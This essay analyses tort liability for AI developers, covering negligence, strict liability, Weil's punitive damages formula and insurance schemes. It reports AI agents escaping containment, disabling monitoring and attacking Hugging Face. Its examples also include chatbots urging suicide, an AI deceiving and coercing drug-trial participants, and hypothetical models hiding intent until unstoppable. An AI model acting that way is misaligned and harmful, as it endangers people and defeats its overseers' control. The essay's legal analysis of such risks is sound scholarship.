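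### Letting the malfunction prove the breach

Some failures are bad enough to suggest carelessness without further evidence. A chatbot might urge a child to commit suicide, or agree with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him. Lawyers for the victim's family could probably find evidence of what the developer did wrong, but the search costs money and reduces what the family can expect from a settlement.

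Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for these cases. If the plaintiff showed that the model had clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find a breach without further evidence. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and under a stronger version it would have to prove that it had. The proposal extends the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets juries infer carelessness from an accident that seldom happens without it.

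Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests they could look for conduct that would be criminal in a human, a violation of clear public expectations about safety, or behaviour the developer specifically meant to prevent.

This would meet part of Weil's objection, because plaintiffs could reach a jury without naming the missing precaution. They could still lose if the developer persuaded the jury that no reasonable precaution would have worked, which is the case Weil worries about most. The doctrine also wouldn't help a patient whose chatbot gave a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan accepts that result because he thinks strict liability for honest diagnostic errors would discourage companies from offering a very useful service.

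Making it easier for plaintiffs to reach a jury might also reduce what the public learns about developers, because plaintiffs would have less reason to search company files. Ramakrishnan expects this reduction to be small, partly because plaintiffs can win larger awards with evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one of the first suits, over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini.

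### Reasons not to look for risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that the prospect of lawsuits, under any form of tort liability, discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, although society depends on them to do both.

In the $50 billion example, an internal report that put the risk at 1% would help a plaintiff prove breach, whereas a developer that had never made an estimate could argue that the risk was only 0.5%. The plaintiff could reply that failing to investigate was careless, but would then have to show what an investigation would have found. The report would matter less under strict liability, because the developer would owe compensation regardless of what it had known. Plaintiffs could still use the report to show that the model caused the harm or to seek punitive damages.

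On this point, strict liability seems somewhat better than negligence, though neither gives developers much reason to publish bad news. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt.

### The law so far

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product.

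The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Megan Garcia brought after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases. No jury therefore decided whether the companies had been careless, and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

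A California statute prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model strict liability bill for legislatures to adopt.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing that differing liability rules would hurt small developers and that the norms of AI were too new for existing tort law. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

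Florida has brought ten claims against OpenAI, including two for negligence and two for product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). By mid-November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns harm during testing. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face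 told it, days later. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. It makes no negligence or strict liability claim, though the argument above sounds like one about negligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. Because the state isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face, the court won't have to put a value on L. The state also complains of an externality, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

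OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. But Boone notes that the state uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one that internal agents could disable monitoring. This is the risk of disclosure that Ramakrishnan describes, although the state also accuses OpenAI of revealing too little. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

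If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it might have trouble recovering purely financial losses. The formula would be easier to apply than in the $50 billion example. B would be the cost of better containment and monitoring, and L would be the cost of the break-in. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court that also knew the total number of tests could estimate how often containment fails, but would still have little basis for estimating the chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe.

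## Harms too large for anyone to pay

When a model could cause a catastrophe, the Hand formula requires more expensive precautions. But courts enforce the formula by making careless defendants pay, and no AI developer could pay for $10 trillion of harm. A defendant that can't pay the full damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it.

Weil described three kinds of uninsurable harm in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, a lesser catastrophe might stop the courts from working, and some harms would cost more than a company and its insurer could pay. As he understood it, the largest insurance policies at the time covered around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use.

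### Why bankruptcy limits deterrence

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 2-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the formula requires it if it costs less than $10 billion.

But the developer can lose only $100 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts its expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. Under negligence, if courts never make mistakes, the precaution saves the developer the full $200 million, because a careful developer owes nothing even if the disaster happens.

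| Cost of the precaution | Required by the formula | Taken under strict liability | Taken under perfect negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $150 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | Yes | No | No |

Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue for negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the first could cause $1 trillion in harm and the second $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. The developer's lawyers could then recommend safety measures to its leaders as protection against bankruptcy.

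His second example shows how limited this advantage is. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss if liable | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
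| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if courts accept that as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million and owes no damages. Reasonable care under the Hand formula is the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer chooses the basic one and accepts the liability.

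Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes. That can't be right for the comprehensive one, because a company that cares only about money wouldn't spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million. Negligence creates better incentives than strict liability here, but only for fairly cheap precautions.

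### Weil's punitive damages formula

Weil wants courts to charge developers for uninsurable risks when their models cause smaller harms that they can pay for. In his main example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. Some participants become ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe and couldn't have been confident that it would fail only in this limited way. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would pay for the illnesses, plus punitive damages for the risk of something far worse.

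Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets each plaintiff's punitive award at

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm at the time the developer trained or deployed the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
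- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm, N, is $80 billion. If the model does $100 million of compensable harm, a plaintiff who suffered 1% of it gets $1 million in compensation and, with average elasticity, $800 million in punitive damages. The plaintiff might not keep it all. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

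Courts don't value lives this way. In almost every state, wrongful death damages cover what relatives lost but not the value of the dead person's life to that person. Weil notes that, taken literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero. He wants legislatures to change it.

### Do the awards add up to N?

The formula is meant to make developers expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause. Whether it succeeds depends on CT, which Weil defines in two ways. He first calls it the total expected compensable harm, then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has "actually done".

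Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) uses the harm that occurred to calculate punitive damages. In its version of the drug trial, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $2 billion. Each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages, and the awards total exactly N.

But the developer pays these awards only if the smaller accident happens. In the extinction example, suppose the $100 million accident had a 10% chance. If CT is the harm that occurred, the awards total $80 billion, but the developer's expected payment beforehand was only a tenth of that, $8 billion. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, $10 million, every award is ten times larger and the total is $800 billion. The developer's expected payment is then the right amount, $80 billion, but only if it could pay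 the full $800 billion.

The developer worth $100 billion couldn't pay the punitive damages in full. Its precaution lowers N from $20 billion to $10 billion, so taking it should ideally save the developer $10 billion in punitive damages. The table shows how much it would actually save, leaving out compensation for the smaller accident and assuming that the precaution doesn't affect that accident's likelihood.

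| Chance of the smaller accident | Saving if CT is the harm that occurred | Saving if CT is the harm expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $0 |
| 1% | $100 million | $0 |

If the chance is 10% and CT is the expected harm, the awards would total $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it. Either amount would take everything the developer has, so the precaution saves it nothing. Basing the awards on the harm that occurred makes the developer pay too little, but still gives it some reason to be careful. The resulting saving, together with the $100 million saved under strict liability, would be just enough to justify a $1 billion precaution.

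### Would courts allow it?

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so a plaintiff can't get them for ordinary carelessness or under strict liability alone. Weil answers that they exist mainly to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough, and that compensation can fall short even when the defendant had no bad intentions. Calandrillo (2012) similarly calls for punitive damages whenever a defendant has escaped liability for earlier harm, even by luck.

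Weil's proposal goes further than Calandrillo's because it bases punitive damages on harm that never happened, whereas Calandrillo's earlier victims really were harmed. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that no precedent does this. Weil thinks courts could make the change but expects that legislatures will have to. Recklessness may sometimes be easier to prove than he suggests, though. Ramakrishnan thinks that a developer who defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it couldn't reduce the risk "would invite a punitive damages award".

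The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's drug trial and 800 to 1 in the extinction example. Weil says some precedents allow high multiples, and that a statute announcing the rule in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. But even with notice, a defendant could still object that an award is out of proportion to the plaintiff's injury.

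### Guessing the size of N

If the jury put the risk of extinction at one in ten million instead of one in a million, N would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion. Weil expects juries to choose a figure that a reasonable person with the developer's information could have reached, not to find the true risk. Evaluators could help by listing ways the model might cause a catastrophe and estimating, for each, the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for N, since the list would probably miss some possibilities.

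Weil also points out that regulators have to make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before a failure has revealed anything about the model. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation. He told AXRP that juries' estimates could be rough as long as they weren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

A developer will pay less than the average award if some of the possible awards would bankrupt it. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion would pay only $60 billion on average, because it couldn't pay the larger award in full. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, writes that when awards are this unpredictable, developers may find a strong legal team a safer investment than safety work.

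### Catastrophes without smaller accidents

The proposal also depends on developers expecting smaller accidents. One could happen if a model tried to take over its server and failed, or if it cared only about finishing a drug trial and didn't mind being caught afterwards. But if a model behaved well until nobody could stop it, there would be no earlier accident for which courts could award damages. Weil accepts that punitive damages would deter too little if developers considered smaller accidents unlikely. He doubts that they are unlikely, but says he doesn't know how often they would precede a catastrophe.

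Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies that this wouldn't reduce their expected punitive damages unless they eliminated all compensable harm. His reply is correct only if CT is the harm expected beforehand and the developer can pay the resulting awards. If CT is the harm that occurred, cutting the chance of the accident in the extinction example from 10% to 5% reduces expected punitive damages from $8 billion to $4 billion, even though the risk of extinction stays the same.

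His other reply is that the formula gives more weight to injuries that share a remedy with the catastrophe. The weighting affects which plaintiffs get the money, but not the total the developer pays. If every injury is only weakly related to the catastrophe, EP and EA are both low, their ratio still averages 1, and the awards still add up to N.

### A fixed schedule or compulsory insurance

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", named after a slang term for an AI that rapidly improves itself. As AXRP describes it, a court would go through a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages would rise by a set formula with each item that applied. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it weights every item equally, and that many items aren't simple yes-or-no questions. He would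 still welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well, and a legislature could require juries to use it.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy or investors would put up enough capital instead. This would help with developers who underestimate the risk or expect no smaller accidents, because the insurer would judge the risk itself. Harvard College (2026) listed the insurance requirement as part of Weil's framework when announcing his February 2026 talk.

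The main difficulty is how much insurers can cover. The precaution in the running example lowers the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, so under strict liability it saves the developer and its insurer, on average, one-thousandth of the most they could pay. Spending $1 billion on it would be justified only if they could pay at least $1 trillion. Weil treats harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable in his draft, but the limit he mentioned to AXRP was $10 billion. Many policies also exclude punitive damages, and some states forbid insuring against them.

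Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar, raises a different objection in The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*. He argues that strict liability would make businesses insure against injuries that victims' own policies already cover, and customers would pay for both through higher prices. This worry is reasonable for everyday injuries, but not for a catastrophe that would also overwhelm the victims' insurers.

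### The nuclear model

US law limits how much nuclear power companies can owe for an accident and requires them to buy insurance up to the limit. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for events in which an AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself. Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity without making them more careful.

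With a $200 billion cap and full insurance, the precaution in the running example would save a developer $200 million, twice as much as under strict liability without insurance. Developers would take the precaution if it cost $150 million but not if it cost $1 billion. Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public would bear all losses above the cap. He thinks that may be acceptable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

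Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as well as pay claims. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, and with little competition between them, they would have good reason to take on this extra work.

AI companies could also share liability directly. Ten developers worth $100 billion each could pay $1 trillion between them, a tenth of the harm in the example. Weil thinks joint liability would raise the amount they could pay by less than a factor of ten. The company that caused the disaster would still lose no more than its own $100 billion, so sharing liability would improve its behaviour only if the others watched it closely.

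Nuclear companies watch each other. Many insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which requires them to join an industry body that inspects plants. That body once showed a utility's board warnings that the utility's two top executives had ignored, which led to their firing. To do the same, AI developers would have to give their rivals similar access.

### The government as insurer

Trout proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks before anything goes wrong. The government would cover the harm, and developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. In the running example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it, so a developer would have good reason to spend $1 billion on the precaution. The fees would help pay for safety research.

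A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk. Each expert would also predict how the others would answer, and experts would be paid most for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If most experts answer honestly, this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honesty the most profitable strategy for the rest. Because developers have a reason to understate the risk, Trout would make sure that most respondents were independent, and might ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. The method encourages experts to report what they believe, but doesn't ensure that their beliefs are accurate.

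The way Trout sets the fee could also weaken the incentive. He criticizes US nuclear fees for depending on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the computation a developer uses in training, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. A developer that halved the risk without training a smaller model might pay the same fee. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions.

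Weil opposes taxing AI risk in advance because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model is before its developer deploys it. But an insurer would have to make the same judgment before selling the policy he wants to require.
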